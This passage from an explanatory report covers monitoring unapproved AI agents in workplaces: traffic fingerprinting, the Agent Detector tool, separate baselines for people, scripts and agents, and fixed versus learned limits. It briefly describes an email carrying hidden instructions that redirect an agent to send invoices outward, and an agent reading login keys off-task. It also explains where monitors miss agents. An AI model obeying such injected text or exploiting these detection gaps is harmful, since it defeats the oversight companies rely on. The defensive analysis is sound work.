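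Li and colleagues also gave each run its own virtual network, so no other program's packets got mixed in. On an office laptop, the agent shares the connection with a mail program, software updates and the user's own browsing. The researchers acknowledge that traffic in real deployments may be timed differently.

The other datasets do not fill the gap. The unfamiliar traffic in AgentPrint's harder test also came from agents, and a script typed the prompts in place of human users. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded both single exchanges with a model and the work of agent teams, but trained a separate classifier for each and did not test whether a classifier could tell the two apart. A suitable experiment would have a person, a script and an agent each collect the same supplier invoices from the same office network, with the usual background traffic running, and then test whether a classifier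 could identify which of the three had done it.

### What the employer learns about its staff

Li and colleagues present traffic analysis as a way to audit agents without reading private content. This is an advantage over a proxy that decrypts everything, because the analyst never sees the text of an employee's prompts. They acknowledge that an attacker could use the same methods to infer people's private activities; an employer could do so too.

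The methods may suit profiling better than security work. A security team has to judge a single run, and a mistake leaves an analyst investigating an innocent employee's laptop. Someone profiling a person can collect weeks of traffic, so that occasional errors average out. In AgentPrint's tests, guesses about occupation improved with the number of agents observed.

An employer already knows its employees' occupations, so inferences about their health or politics are more sensitive. AgentPrint used a language model to assess what the use of each of 12,432 GPTs would reveal by itself. The model classified 110 of them as pointing directly to something specific about the user's health, and 25 to a political orientation. These numbers are small and depend on the model's classifications, but an employee who consults an agent about a particular illness has a good reason not to want that in a security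 log.

Traffic analysis is less useful to a security team than the accuracy figures suggest. Even when an alert is correct, the team still doesn't know which program or user caused the traffic, and Canale and Soulis point out that it needs trained models for each agent and provider. ANT's results best support using traffic analysis to detect agents that attack websites, because those attacks consist of network traffic. Recording every employee's packets to catch malicious coding is much harder to justify, since several methods missed it completely and the laptop holds better evidence.

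When the accounts clerk works from a hotel, her employer's sensor no longer records her traffic, but the hotel's network can collect the same sizes and times. Model services can reduce what these reveal by adding random padding, sending tokens in batches or inserting extra packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three measures and found that each made a conversation's topic harder to infer, though none hid it completely. A service cannot apply these measures against the hotel alone, so they will also make her employer's classifier less accurate.

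## Finding unapproved agents on employees' computers

A network sensor cannot show which program on a laptop called a model, and it misses calls to a model that runs on the laptop itself. The laptop holds better evidence because Windows keeps a table of open connections and the program behind each one. Agent Detector, an open-source Windows tool that Canale and Soulis described in November 2026, reads this table and several other local records to find unapproved AI agents.

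The tool is meant to find agents run by employees who are not trying to hide them. Some employees install a well-known coding agent without asking the IT department. Others write their own agents, which are harder to find. Suppose a colleague of the accounts clerk writes a forty-line Python script that sends invoices to a model and runs the commands that come back. The script has no installer or product name, and Windows lists it only as python.exe.

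### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A security team could flag any program that connects to a remote service and starts a shell (the program that carries out typed instructions). This rule would catch such a script, but it would also flag npm, a standard installer for JavaScript packages. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs shell commands between messages, while npm downloads packages over an encrypted connection and starts a shell to run their set-up scripts.

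Canale and Soulis formalise the problem by describing a running program p by its behaviour, β(p), and its identity, ι(p). Behaviour includes the programs that p starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity covers any name that identifies p's software or the service p contacts. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour therefore gives both the same result, f(a) = f(b). If only a is an agent, the detector must either miss it or raise a false alarm about b.

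The researchers call this statement trivial, and its importance depends on how common twins are. An exact twin is easy to make by replacing the model's address in an agent's script with the address of a package index. The installer npm is only a near twin, because its timing and volume differ from an agent's.

A more sophisticated behavioural detector might use those differences. A model's answer arrives token by token, a pattern the traffic classifiers in the previous section use, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of an answer. Canale and Soulis accept this possibility and leave such a detector for future work. Their argument is against rules that check only which programs run and whether they have connections.

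The identity of the remote service is enough to tell the two programs apart, since one contacts a model and the other a package index. It does not distinguish an agent from a chat program, which contacts the same model but runs no commands. Agent Detector's main rule therefore requires that a program be communicating with a model and have started a shell or a similar program.

### What the tool reads on a laptop

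Agent Detector scans two minutes after each login and then every hour. During the test described below, it collected this evidence about a commercial agent and a home-made one on the same computer:

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | claude.exe, which had started two kinds of shell | python.exe, which had started a shell |
| Remote service | Anthropic's address range | Anthropic's address range |
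| Configuration | Its settings and data folders | None |
| Installed software | A code-editor extension, a package and a launcher | None |
| Execution history | Recent activity in its project-history folder | None |

A commercial agent leaves evidence even when it is not running. The home-made script can be found only while it is active.

The tool decides whether a remote service is a model using a catalogue of 184 entries, each a web address, a pattern of addresses or a numerical range. The entries cover model companies, resellers that offer many companies' models, and services that coding tools use. The catalogue also lists program names, folders and other traits that identify 39 products.

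Windows records the IP address of each connection but not the name of the service. Anthropic publishes address ranges reserved for its service, so the tool can recognise connections to it. Many other model services share addresses with unrelated websites. For these, the tool checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names that programs have looked up. It treats a connection to a shared address as weak evidence and reports a probable agent only if the program that made it has also started a shell.

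The tool detects local models differently, by checking for programs that offer a model to other programs on the same laptop and for the software libraries that run models. It ignores browser connections to AI services, which the researchers leave to the organisation's web proxy. It can therefore recognise an agent inside a browser only from what is installed.

The catalogue needs constant maintenance. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges. Another led to a false report of leftovers from GitHub's command-line agent, because a different GitHub product had begun to use the same folder.

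### Twelve agents and nine harmless workloads

Canale and Soulis tested the tool on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents. Every few seconds, most of these contacted a real model service with an invalid key, so no model answered, and sent a harmless command to a shell. Three more programs were AI components that lacked the full agent loop, such as an MCP server running alone. They also ran nine harmless workloads: three exact twins, five ordinary programming jobs, and a script that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

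Each program ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers ran the whole set five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator. They compared the tool with a list of known program names and with two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flagged Python and similar script-running programs if they had a secure web connection and a shell, and the broader one flagged any program that had both. These are the results with ordinary user rights, where a detection counts if it occurred in most of the five runs:

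| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. The broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows file manager on the same computer. The list of names could not match any of the 12 agents, because they were all home-made.

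Agent Detector missed some cases despite its perfect score. Two agents triggered it in only three of the five runs, so it found 56 of 60 cases. In the administrator runs, it found 11 of the 12 agents and missed the other every time because the scans happened to fall just after that agent had closed its connection.

The researchers also changed two of the tool's rules after seeing its mistakes on these same programs. The first version flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the second missed all four agents whose model services share addresses with other websites. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these five programs no longer count as fair tests, which leaves eight agents and eight harmless workloads.

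The score also depends on what counts as finding an agent. For two of the 12, the tool reported only that a program was communicating with a model, so it found ten under a stricter standard that requires a report of a probable agent. It also flagged all three AI components, though for one, a script with no tools, it reported only communication with a model. The researchers exclude these components from the precision because an organisation may want to know about them. Counting them as false alarms would lower the precision to 12 out of 15, or 0.80.

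The precision of the behavioural rules depends just as much on which programs the researchers chose. Without the three twins, the narrower rule would have produced nine correct alerts and one false one, a precision of 0.90. The researchers decided how many twins to include, and nobody knows how many near twins run on an ordinary office laptop.

The test used so few programs that the 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00, which overlaps the intervals for both behavioural rules. Canale and Soulis say that the test is too small to rank detectors. The three twins are still enough to show that a kind of failure occurs, because neither rule can separate agents from them. The test cannot give a false-alarm rate for a company. Zero false alarms among nine workloads is compatible with a true rate of about a third. Even if only 1% of 1,000 laptops ran something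 that confused the tool, ten employees would see a mistaken warning every hour.

### What an hourly scan misses

The half-minute test favoured the tool because the scans came within seconds of each agent starting, when the DNS cache usually still held the model service's name. Canale and Soulis ran a separate experiment three times, in which agents held a connection open to each of four services with shared addresses while the tool scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes.

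For Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, the tool could identify the service for two to five minutes. For OpenAI, it could do so once for 55 seconds, once for ten seconds and once not at all. After that, the connections stayed open, but the tool could no longer link them to a model. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open for an hour. Connections to Anthropic's reserved addresses do not have this problem.

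Another experiment used an agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The tool scanned 40 times at random intervals and reported the agent in 15 scans (38%). Only four scans also detected one of the agent's short-lived shells.

The effect of that 38% depends on how long the agent works. If it runs for seven minutes, an hourly scan has about a 12% chance of falling within that time, and therefore about a 4% chance of finding the agent. If it keeps up the same pattern for eight hours, eight scans have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once, provided that each scan comes at a random point in the agent's cycle. The tool is therefore much better at finding agents in constant use than a script that someone runs once a week.

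A scan takes about 154 milliseconds, and a day of hourly scans uses less than ten seconds of processor time. Scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes a day and catch more short tasks. It would not help find agents that run in the cloud or inside a virtual machine, or agents that reach a model through a service that is not in the catalogue.

Security software that logs programs continuously could catch very short tasks, but it would have to store and process far more data. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw Scanner* describes a free tool that searches such logs for OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and edit files. The tool runs nothing on the laptop, but it looks only for OpenClaw.

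### Telling the employee

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with enough confidence, it opens a window that lists the agent and links to the company's AI policy. The user must tick a box confirming they have read the policy before the window will close. The tool does not block or remove anything, but the window reappears each time a scan finds the agent.

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents would push employees towards personal devices and other places the organisation cannot monitor. Most of these employees act in good faith, so telling them about the policy and the approved alternatives may be enough. The researchers have not tested this on real employees and acknowledge that people may tire of an hourly notice.

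The closest commercial product, a preview feature in Microsoft's Defender security software, takes the opposite approach. It finds named agents on Windows, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. It counts one agent per user, device and type, so Claude Code running in 15 folders on one user's computer is a single entry. The scans run without notifying users, according to Microsoft guidance that Canale and Soulis quote. The list of supported products does not include home-made scripts. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) expected the feature to leave preview in the second half of 2026.

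A tool that inspects staff computers is a form of workplace monitoring, and Canale and Soulis discuss the European and French rules for it. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires an employer to have a legal basis. Canale and Soulis suggest the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, though public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. Consent would not work, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Ticking the box therefore records that the employee received the information, not that they agreed to the monitoring. It does not prove that they read the information, since any program running under their account could create the same record.

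The GDPR also requires employers to collect no more than they need. Agent Detector does not read prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It records that a key for a model service exists but not the key itself, although it has to read some programs' memory briefly to check for one.

Hourly reports add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Scanning every five minutes would improve detection, but it would also make that timeline much more detailed and so reduce employees' privacy. Canale and Soulis advise organisations to assume that they need a formal impact assessment, and to decide how long they keep the reports and who may search them.

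French law also requires employers to tell staff about a monitoring device before it collects personal information about them, and companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council. Agent Detector has a silent mode for counting false alarms before any notices appear, but a French employer would have to announce that trial too. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive, so an employer would have to take that into account before scanning every laptop hourly.

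### How many unapproved agents there are

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make unapproved software multiply, because they create scripts and automations that nobody has approved. Their model tracks the number of these creations, X, from month to month:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Here A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ things a month. Every month, the organisation or its staff retire a share δ of the existing creations. A share φ of the creations are themselves agents, and each of those makes σ new ones a month on its own. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

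The researchers' illustrative values are 0.10 for σφ and 0.5 for ρ. If the organisation retires 5% of the creations each month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month, doubling roughly every 14 months. If it retires 15% each month, the total settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), or ten creations per employee.

The exponential growth follows from the assumptions, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They know of no measurement of σ, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. A nightly download script written by the clerk's agent adds to the total once, but it cannot write further scripts. The model also omits limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. It gives a reason to find and retire old automations but does not predict how fast they will spread.

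Surveys do not establish how common unapproved agents are, partly because their questions differ. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, by the identity software company Okta, reports that 52% of 492 office workers had used an AI tool without approval, while 90% of 292 executives were confident that they knew which tools their staff used. The share of workers who had used unapproved tools ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States. These figures include ordinary chatbots, and they are probably too high for employees in general because all the workers surveyed had used AI in the previous three months.

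A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) gives a figure of 29% of employees for agents specifically, but it comes from a survey of data security professionals, who are not typical of the workforce. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unapproved agent activity.

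In IBM's study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, unapproved AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than twice the share of the year before, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Unapproved AI is therefore common in security incidents, but the figure doesn't measure how many laptops have an agent on them. Canale and Soulis propose measuring this by running their tool silently across a group of employees for several weeks.

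Even that study would miss agents that employees build inside online services. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports that Nudge Security, which monitors its customers' use of such services, found a median of seven agents in organisations that had any. These agents don't run on company laptops, and they often have the permissions of the employee who built them. An organisation has to look for them in its sign-in and permission logs, where their actions often appear under that employee's name.

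## Separate baselines for people, scripts and agents

Suppose the accounts clerk, her colleague's nightly script and her invoice agent all use the clerk's account, so the mail and file services log everything under her name. To notice an intruder on the account, the security team needs a baseline of normal activity, and it must first decide whose activity that should be.

Baselines in computer security go back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her model starts from audit records with six fields: the subject that acted, the action, the object it acted on, any error, the resources used, and the time. The system uses these records to build profiles of each subject's normal behaviour, such as the number of files it reads in a day. One of her tests treats a new value as abnormal if it is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean of earlier values.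 Denning expected most subjects to be people at terminals, but she allowed for programs that act on a person's behalf. That allowance doesn't help with the clerk's account, because the subject field contains her name in all three cases.

Companies now sell products derived from this model as user-behaviour analytics. *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018) traces its best-known use, in security, to a 2014 market guide by the research firm Gartner, and lists Exabeam among the main products. Today these products are usually called user and entity behaviour analytics, because they also cover devices and programs.

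### What a pooled average hides

Here is an example with invented figures. On an average day the clerk reads 80 files, with a standard deviation of 20. Her agent runs on 30% of days, regardless of how busy she is, and reads another 2,000. If the security team pools everything under her name, the daily count has these statistics:

- Mean: 80 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 680 files
- Variance: 20² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 2,000² = 840,400
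- Standard deviation: √840,400 ≈ 917 files

On a day when the agent is idle, an intruder signs in with the clerk's password and reads 600 files. The day's total is 680, which equals the pooled mean but is 30 standard deviations above the clerk's own mean.

| Day | Files read | Deviations from the pooled mean | Deviations from the clerk's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 80 | −0.7 | 0 |
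| Clerk and agent | 2,080 | 1.5 | 0, with the agent counted separately |
| Clerk and an intruder who reads 600 files | 680 | 0 | 30 |
| Clerk and an intruder who reads 2,000 files | 2,080 | 1.5 | 100 |

Suppose the team raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean. With the pooled baseline, the limit is about 3,430 files a day, so an intruder could read about 3,350 files on a quiet day without triggering an alert. With the clerk's own baseline, the limit is 140 files, so the intruder could read about 60.

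The agent has this effect both because it reads so much and because it runs often. If an account reaches a count on a share p of days, that count can be at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, however large it is. For p = 0.3 the maximum is 1.53. The script would distort the baseline less. If it read 300 files every night, it would raise the pooled mean by 300 but leave the standard deviation unchanged.

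The team could instead use the median and the median absolute deviation, as RITA does, so that the agent's days have little effect on the baseline. If the clerk's daily counts follow a bell curve, the pooled median is about 91 files and the median absolute deviation about 25. The intruder's total of 680 would then stand out clearly, but so would every day the agent runs, causing about nine false alerts a month.

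A more flexible model could learn that the account has two kinds of day, with and without the agent. It would flag a total of 680, which fits neither. But it would miss an intruder who read 2,000 files on a day without the agent, because the total would be the same as on an ordinary day with it. No analysis of the daily count can separate those two days, so the team has to find out which program or session read the files.

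### Finding the source of each action

An agent that works in a mailbox usually has an OAuth grant, which a user gives to let an application act on their account without the password. The service gives the application a token to present with each request. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed recommends starting with the log of these grants and looking for outside applications that have broad permissions, such as full mailbox access, and that only one employee has approved. Ahmed is the chief executive of Resemble AI, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated media, and he also recommends that companies spend money on agent detection, but they can follow his advice about logs without buying anything.

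Running this search on the clerk's account would find the agent if she connected it through a grant. Whenever the agent later opens a message, a service can use the token to record the application's identifier beside the clerk's name.

Ahmed would next search the audit logs of the company's main online applications for personal API keys, which are long passwords that users create for programs, and trace how each key is used. A key shows that software is at work, but the software could be a script rather than an agent. If the nightly script uses a personal key, the team can move it to a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, so that the script's activity no longer appears in the clerk's record. An agent can also have its own identity if the services it uses support one.

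Ahmed's third source is outbound traffic to model providers from machines that have no business reason to contact them. This traffic is also useful evidence on machines that do have a reason. If calls to a model alternate with searches of the clerk's mailbox for several minutes, an agent is probably running the searches, although a person with a chat window open could produce a similar pattern over a short period. Process records from the laptop can settle some of these cases by showing which program made each connection.

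An agent that operates the clerk's own browser is the hardest to separate from her. It uses the session she opened, from her usual address, and needs no grant or key. Unless the laptop records which program is controlling the browser, the agent's activity in the service's log looks "like that person being very busy", in the words of Ahmed, quoted by Help Net Security. He suggests looking for speeds that no employee could reach, such as 400 emails read in two minutes, but this check would miss slower agents, and a script can read that fast too.

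Here is how the team might attribute one invented day on the account:

| Time | Activity under the clerk's name | Other evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 37 invoices saved to the shared folder | Process record on an office server names the script | Script |
| 09:12 | Three messages opened | Mail program on the clerk's laptop | Clerk |
| 11:40 | 14 mailbox searches in 90 seconds | Token belonging to the agent | Agent |
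| 11:43 | Supplier's messages opened in the browser | Process record shows the agent's program controlling the browser | Agent |
| 12:20 | New API key created | Clerk's browser; no process record | Unknown |
| 15:30 | 600 files read | Clerk's password; unfamiliar address | Unknown |

The team should leave the unknown entries out of all three baselines. If it added the 600 files to the clerk's history, a later theft of that size would look less unusual. The team can still compare the unknown entries with the clerk's baseline, which is the strictest of the three for reading files, and raise an alert.

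Gaps in attribution lead to more false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), Canale, one of the two researchers behind Agent Detector, simulated the logs of a company with 200 employees and built a baseline for each person, device, service, job and container. Canale then deleted some of the identifiers that link records from different systems. When each identifier had a 30% chance of being missing from an event, false alarms from the baselines rose from 318 to 512 a day.

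### What to compare each source with

A person's activity is best compared with their own history first, and then with their colleagues' activity. If every clerk in the department reads 300 files on the last day of the quarter, it isn't surprising that this clerk does too. A company can take its groups of colleagues from staff records or form them from the way people sign in. Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, compared the two approaches on sign-ins from a large company and reported a reduction in alerts. Several of the researchers worked at Securonix, which sells behaviour analytics. Groups based on sign-ins could be wrong when people share accounts with their agents, because a clerk whose agent works at night might be grouped with other employees whose agents do the same,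 instead of with the other clerks. The company should therefore separate the agents' activity before it forms the groups.

A script's traffic should be compared with its usual schedule and destinations. In Canale's simulation, baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks in which an intruder copied unusually large amounts of data between sites. When Canale calculated what was normal for each account, database table and hour, and did the same for each copying process, the system found 29 of 39 data thefts it had previously missed, with no extra false alarms. Canale designed this fix after seeing the thefts it was meant to catch, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

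An agent's hours and traffic volume are not very informative, since both depend on what the clerk asks for. The Exabeam security officer's article in TechRadar lists features that should be steadier: the applications an agent uses, the services it calls, the data it reads or changes, the business process it supports and its level of privilege. For example, it is normal for a finance agent to open the accounting system, but worth investigating if it opens the personnel system. The article also recommends checking whether the sequence of actions still fits the agent's objective, since individually permitted steps can be harmful in combination.

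To check whether an agent is doing its task, the team has to know what the task is. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the transport company Uber that collects this information from employees' laptops. Every hour, the system reads the history files of three coding agents and reconstructs each session, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. It then uses language models to check whether the actions fit the request. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads the laptop's login keys and contacts an outside address, those actions clearly don't fit the request. The system reduces employees' privacy because the company has to collect their prompts. Uber keeps the records for 13 months and restricts access to security staff.

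| Source | Compared with | Main features | Learning period | Typical alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Own history and colleagues | Hours, devices, locations, applications, files read | Several weeks or more, including a month end | The clerk reads 600 files from a new address |
| Script | Its schedule and destinations | Start time, running time, destinations, volume for that hour | A few complete runs, or none if the team can read the code | The 2 a.m. download runs at noon or contacts a fifth portal |
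| Agent | Its task, tools, permitted data and responsible person | Applications, types of data, privilege, order of actions, the request behind each run | None for fixed limits; starts again after a major change for anything learned | The agent sends invoices to an address that its task does not involve |

The learning periods are rough estimates, and in practice a company needs longer before the alerts are useful. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) quotes a 2018 Gartner report in which clients needed three to six months to set up and tune a behaviour-analytics system.

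The agent's row includes the responsible person so that an analyst knows who to ask about an unusual run, which may have an innocent explanation that only the clerk can give. For the script, the person to ask is the colleague who wrote it, although the account is the clerk's.

### When the agent or its surroundings change

An agent can change a lot in three to six months. Its supplier may replace the model, the clerk may rewrite its instructions, and someone may connect a new tool. Any of these can change the agent's behaviour without anything being wrong. If a new model reads 3,000 files per run where the old one read 2,000, a baseline learned from the old model will flag every run. The team can reduce these false alarms by recording the model, instructions and list of tools with each run, and restarting the learned part of the baseline when one of them changes. It can keep the limits on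 data and destinations, since an agent with a better model still has no reason to read personnel files.

The clerk's baseline may need updating too. Once the agent takes over the search for missing invoices, she may read 40 files a day instead of 80. An intruder who read 60 files would then bring her total to 100, still well below the old limit of 140.

The behaviour of people and scripts changes too. When Canale added a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday to the simulated company, the baselines' false alarms rose from 317 to 393 a day.

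A new agent has no history. Denning's design could generate a new user's profile from a template, and a company could likewise build a new agent's profile from the records of other employees who use the same agent. This works for traits that come from the software, such as the services it calls, but less well for traits that depend on the job, because an engineer's copy of the agent reads different files from the clerk's. It is safer to start by giving the new agent read-only access to a few folders and having the clerk approve anything else it tries to do. The team can later use the record of her approvals to set the agent's limits.

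Misuse may already be under way when the baseline period begins. If the intruder reads 600 files a day on three of the 30 days used to calculate the clerk's own baseline, the mean rises from 80 to 140 and the standard deviation from 20 to 181. A daily total of 680 is then 2.98 standard deviations above the mean, just below the alert threshold. This is the same limit that hid the agent in the pooled data, since √(0.9/0.1) is 3. An intruder who is active on one day in ten can therefore read any number of files without reaching three standard deviations, as long as the number is about the same each time.

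The median is a better choice. Three bad days out of 30 barely move it, and because the clerk's own baseline no longer includes the agent, using the median doesn't bring back the nine false alerts a month. It fails only if the misuse occurs on about half the days or more, as it might with software that has been running all along. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that many automated programs are quiet and steady enough to become statistically normal, even though no person could behave so regularly for so long. A fixed rule can catch some of these, for example by flagging a person's account that signs in every ten minutes for three days, however often it has done so before.

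### Learned behaviour or fixed limits

Security companies disagree about how to control agents. One approach is to learn what each agent normally does and investigate departures from it. The Exabeam article argues for this, as do Paul Reid and Jon Baker of AttackIQ in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*. Reid would begin by establishing which tools and data the agents on a network normally use. Baker would look for access that makes no sense for the agent's role and examine what happened before and after it. In TechRadar's *Why self-running agents are creating the biggest security crisis of 2026*, a manager at ExtraHop says someone should investigate if, for example, an agent that normally queries a database for a report suddenly tries to transfer a file to an outside address.

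Exabeam and ExtraHop both sell monitoring products that work this way. AttackIQ sells software that tests a company's defences with simulated attacks, so its commercial interest in this approach is less direct.

Brian Golumbeck of Optiv favours deciding in advance what an agent may do. He told IT Brew that if the agent tries anything else, the company should stop it or ask someone to decide whether to allow it. Optiv advises companies on security and resells other firms' products, so it can earn money from either approach.

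The clerk's account gives each approach some trouble:

| Event | Learned baselines | Fixed limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder reads 600 files with the clerk's password | Alert | No effect, since the clerk may read the files |
| Instructions hidden in an email make the agent send invoices to a stranger | Alert if the recipient is new, probably after the invoices have gone | Stopped if the agent may not send files outside the company |
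| The clerk asks the agent to check five years of invoices | False alert | Allowed |
| The agent looks for a supplier's new web address | Possible false alert | Stopped, or held until someone approves |
| A thief reads 2,000 files on a quiet day with the agent's token | No alert for volume | Allowed if the files are within the agent's limits |

Fixed limits are clearly better against the hidden instructions because they can prevent the loss, while an alert about invoices that have already left the company helps only with the investigation. But fixed limits on the agent do nothing about the intruder who has the clerk's password, since that intruder isn't using the agent. A company can hardly list every file a clerk may need, so for people, only learned baselines are practical.

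Fixed limits also restrict the freedom that makes an agent useful. The clerk's agent could search for a supplier's new address because nobody had given it a list of permitted sites. Golumbeck's approval step deals with this but interrupts the clerk, and she may stop reading the requests if she has to approve twenty a day.

Neither approach, as the table describes it, would catch the theft with the agent's token, because the thief reads files that the agent may read, in a quantity it often reads. But no request from the clerk prompted this run, and a team that records the request behind each run, as Uber does, could notice that. The company could also make the token work only from the agent's usual server.

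A company can combine the two approaches by observing first and then setting limits. Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, recommends this on the company's blog. His method uses microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones and controls which programs may connect across them. Akamai sells software for this. The team first records which process connects to which destination on which port, without blocking anything. It then uses these records to write rules for each agent's role, enforces the rules, and keeps the records for investigating incidents.

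Mapping by process would help attribute traffic on the clerk's laptop, because her mail program and her agent would appear separately even when both contact the same server. It would also catch the agent connecting to an unfamiliar address, but not the intruder's 600 files if they came through a browser that connects to the file service every day, since the process, port and destination would be the same as usual. If an agent was already sending data somewhere it shouldn't during the mapping, the team could mistake that connection for a legitimate one and write it into the rules.

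Schiffer's own evidence that separate baselines are needed is anecdotal. He ran six agents on one small computer at home and had to keep adjusting their settings because they kept trying to reach resources outside the material he had assigned to them. He also cites Cloud Security Alliance research that found about 45 nonhuman identities for every human one in a typical company network. At that ratio, a company of 200 people would have to write rules for 9,000 nonhuman identities, such as accounts and keys. Most would belong to scripts and services, whose rules are fairly easy to write, but someone still has to keep those rules up to date.

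The most sensible approach to the clerk's account is to set fixed limits on the agent's hard-to-undo actions, such as sending files, deleting them or making payments, and to use learned baselines for the clerk's own activity. The script needs little learning because its code already specifies its schedule and destinations. TechRadar's Exabeam article takes a position close to this, describing monitoring as a complement to identity management and policy enforcement. The approach also fits Canale and Soulis's argument that security software trained on malicious behaviour is poorly suited to assessing agents, whose normal actions are whatever their users ask for.

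### How many false alarms to expect

In Canale's simulation, the baselines alone raised 317 false alarms a day in a company of 200 people. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 26 hours. The baselines found 56% of the attacks, but only 7% if the analysts could accept no more than ten false alarms a day.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had explained such results years earlier in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), where they examined why anomaly detection was common in research but rare in working security systems. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding attacks unlike any of them. Normal network activity also varies enormously, and each mistake takes up an analyst's time. Even when a system correctly flags something unusual, the analyst must still work out whether it is harmful, which often depends on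 the company's own rules. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap.

Separate baselines can reduce the variation, since the script's activity is very regular once the team has removed everything else. They also narrow the semantic gap a little, because "the nightly script contacted a fifth portal" is more useful to an analyst than a high score for the clerk's account. *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about existing products, whose unexplained scores leave people reluctant to act. An agent's activity remains varied even when it has its own baseline, so Sommer and Paxson's objections apply most strongly to agents.

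Canale reduced the false alarms by combining weak signals before alerting anyone. Each signal has a strength, s, and comes from a rule that fires f times a day across the company. The signal's weight is w = s / (1 + f/10), so signals from rules that fire often count for less. Each new signal about an account raises the account's risk from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and the risk fades over the following hours.

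Suppose a rule about unusual file volumes fires once a day and a rule about new devices fires 40 times a day, and both fire for the clerk's account with a strength of 0.9. Their weights are 0.82 and 0.18. Together they raise the risk from zero to 0.85, above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7. When Canale applied this method to signals from both baselines and fixed rules, false alarms fell to 30 a day and it found 62% of attacks. After it also suppressed rules that kept firing on known harmless activity, false alarms fell to 11 a day and it found 63% of attacks.

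This method can fail when harmless new events are frequent. Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the company's computers, and the signal for a program running for the first time became so common that its weight fell almost to zero. The system went from finding 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs to finding 5%. Agents that visit unfamiliar sites every day could plausibly weaken the signal for a new destination in the same way. If the team counts that signal separately for people, scripts and agents, a new destination can remain a strong warning for the nightly script even when it means little for the agent.

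The numbers will not carry over to a real company. The simulated baselines learned from only 12 hours of activity, and a longer period would probably have produced fewer false alarms. On the other hand, the simulation assumed nearly perfect logs, and none of its baselines was specifically for AI agents. Its rules also did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, as Sommer and Paxson would have predicted. They found 85% of attacks of the earlier types, but only 22% of attacks of ten types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules.

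Detection was even harder in real logs. Canale applied the baselines to 58 days of sign-ins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had broken into accounts. Signals for a user or machine doing something new fired 32,000 times a day. When allowed up to 100 false alarms a day, the systems Canale evaluated detected the testers only once.

No published field study appears to have measured how many false alarms a company gets when it keeps separate baselines for people, scripts and agents. The closest figure comes from Li and colleagues at Uber, whose system covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The remaining 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys. Many of the false alerts came from long,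 complicated sessions, such as those analysing a large codebase.

That rate applies to a system that reads prompts and tool calls, so learned baselines could perform differently. The same system had raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks in the team's own benchmark, so test results can differ greatly from those in daily use. A company could measure the benefit of separate baselines by calculating both pooled and separate ones from the same logs for several months, without acting on either, and having analysts judge a sample of the alerts from each.

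## A human-or-bot classifier given AI agents to sort

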